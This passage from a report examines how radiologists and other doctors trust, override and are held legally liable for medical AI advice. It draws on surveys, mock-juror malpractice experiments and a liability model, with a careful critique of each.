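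*Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that doctors should be able to understand how an AI reached its recommendation, so they can decide whether to change their own judgement. Lebovitz and colleagues also want more transparent AI, but point out that doctors need time to make sense of explanations. The bone age software could have highlighted the parts of the X-ray that most affected its estimate, but the hospital's version lacked this feature. Explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing, as they did in the experiment with lay people and skin lesions.

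### Trust and repeated false alarms

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and use software that marks suspected bleeding inside the skull on CT.

| Statement (shortened) | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
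| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
| False alarms are rare enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| The extra time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| I look less thoroughly when the AI finds nothing | 6.2% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |

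Only two of the 65 radiologists trusted the AI in a disagreement. The other 63 include those who gave neutral answers, so not all of them distrusted it. The survey was voluntary, so radiologists with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

Frequent false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which people get used to alerts and respond to them less. In written comments, 22 radiologists complained about false alarms, often caused by calcium deposits or image artefacts. But a single survey can't show whether they responded to alerts less over time. About 31% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions, which suggests that they hadn't simply learned to ignore them. The radiologists that Goldsmith-Pinkham followed in practice also rejected fewer flags by their second year with AI.

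What doctors say about AI doesn't always match how they use it. Almost none of the surveyed radiologists trusted the AI in a disagreement, yet radiologists in German breast screening accepted 48% of alerts that contradicted their own reading. These were different radiologists with different software, and a doctor can change her mind after a second look without trusting the AI. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, few radiologists considered the AI inaccurate, but they still gave its predictions little weight.

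The 6.2% who admitted to looking less thoroughly may be an underestimate, because doctors may not notice themselves doing it. The omission errors seen with older mammography software suggest that doctors do look less thoroughly. Del Gaizo and colleagues acknowledge that surveys can't establish whether AI changes diagnostic behaviour.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

In a randomised malpractice experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a blog post by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, gives these details. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the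 patient.

| Missed finding | AI had flagged it | AI had also missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

If the researchers divided participants evenly among the two findings and five versions, each of these differences has a margin of error of about 11 points. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Radiologists were no better protected from liability when an AI had made the same mistake than when no AI was used, according to Xi and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Telling participants the AI's error rate did help the radiologist. When the AI had also missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew the error rate, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities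 for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Axios, 23 November 2026) reports that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose malpractice suits. Its percentages come from the 2025 experiment, so they are not a second result. The article also mentions later work in which Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' malpractice risk.

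The experiment supports a narrower claim than the headline. Every radiologist in it had missed a real disease, so whenever the AI disagreed with the radiologist, the AI was right. No participant judged a case in which a radiologist had followed a false alarm from the AI and ordered a harmful biopsy.

The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, argued that jurors are reluctant to excuse a trained specialist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out and they can see it. If AI had marked the abnormality, jurors could be even less forgiving, because the mark would show that software found it at the time. However, real jurors also hear from opposing experts and discuss the case with one another.

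### How colleagues and patients judge doctors who use AI

Doctors may also care what their colleagues think. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians to judge a fictional doctor as if they were expert witnesses. In Germany, court-appointed experts often have a decisive influence on malpractice cases. The study also included 1,202 US and 1,358 German lay people. It repeated the design of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a 2020 US experiment by Tobia and colleagues.

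The case was about treatment. An AI recommended a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and the doctor's decision | US lay people | German lay people | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
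| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The paper prints the physicians' third rating as 60.07, but its confidence intervals imply that the correct figure is about 6.07.

All three groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so isolating the effect of the AI's advice requires comparing doctors who gave the same dose. Among US lay people, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it hadn't. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's support therefore raised the score by about 0.42 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it raised the score by 0.76 points for the non-standard dose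 and 0.24 for the standard one, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

The physicians therefore showed no sign of considering it unreasonable to follow AI. But they rated one decision, not the doctor's skill, so a doctor might still worry that following AI too often will make her look less competent or easier to replace. The results are also limited as evidence about diagnosis. In addition, Tacconelli and colleagues excluded more than two fifths of participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

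Surveys by West Health and Gallup suggest that doctors may underestimate patients' acceptance of AI. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% of patients would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it. Only 36% of doctors expected most of their patients to be comfortable with this. Thompson describes a gap of 20 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. If every doctor had known that 56% of patients were comfortable, 100% of doctors, not 56%, should have said "most".

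In the survey of clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had received formal training in it. Many may therefore be deciding when to trust AI without much guidance.

### Whether fear of lawsuits makes doctors defer

Suppose an AI flags 100 patients, five of whom have cancer. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, the flag may count against her in court. If she orders more tests for all 100, she avoids that risk, but 95 patients have tests they didn't need. Because she doesn't know which flags are correct, fear of a lawsuit gives her a reason to follow all of them, which might raise her sensitivity but would lower her specificity.

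This is an inference, because the liability experiments measured how people judge doctors, not how doctors diagnose patients. Bernstein shares the concern and told Axios that doctors might order more follow-up scans and examinations to protect themselves. The incentive also applies mainly when the AI flags disease. When the AI also missed the disease, radiologists were no better protected than if they had used no AI, so they have little legal reason to rely on an all-clear.

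Some evidence suggests that doctors feel this pressure. About a third of the radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. The review *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

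Liability could also make doctors rely on AI less. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, presents a theoretical model in which a doctor either quickly confirms the AI's diagnosis or makes her own. She makes her own when:

*θ* × *L* × (*h* − *q*) > extra effort

Here *L* is the loss from an error, *θ* is the share of it she bears, *h* is her accuracy when she diagnoses independently, and *q* is her accuracy when she confirms the AI's answer. In Xiao's example, *L* is 2,000, *h* is 95%, *q* is 90% and the extra effort costs 60. She diagnoses independently only if she bears more than 60% of the loss.

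The model assumes that the doctor is more accurate on her own and that every error costs the same. If she were less accurate on her own, liability would give her no reason to diagnose independently. The mock jurors' verdicts suggest, however, that an error may cost her more if the AI had the right answer. Suppose she bears the whole loss, and errors in her independent diagnoses cost 2,800 instead of 2,000. Diagnosing independently then has an expected cost of 200 (5% of 2,800, plus 60 for the effort), the same as confirming the AI's answer (10% of 2,000). If independent errors cost more than 2,800, she would always confirm the AI's answer, even though she would make half as many errors on her own.

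Liu and Wu's trial provides the closest experimental evidence. Telling physicians they bore full responsibility made no clear difference to their accuracy, but a statement on a screen is a weak substitute for the threat of a lawsuit.

The American Medical Association adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 that could change these incentives. It will seek laws to protect doctors who reject AI advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws would weaken the legal reason to act on every flag. The association also wants to protect doctors when AI they used as intended harms patients, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI angst*. That could make doctors more willing to use good advice but also give them less reason to check whether the advice is good.
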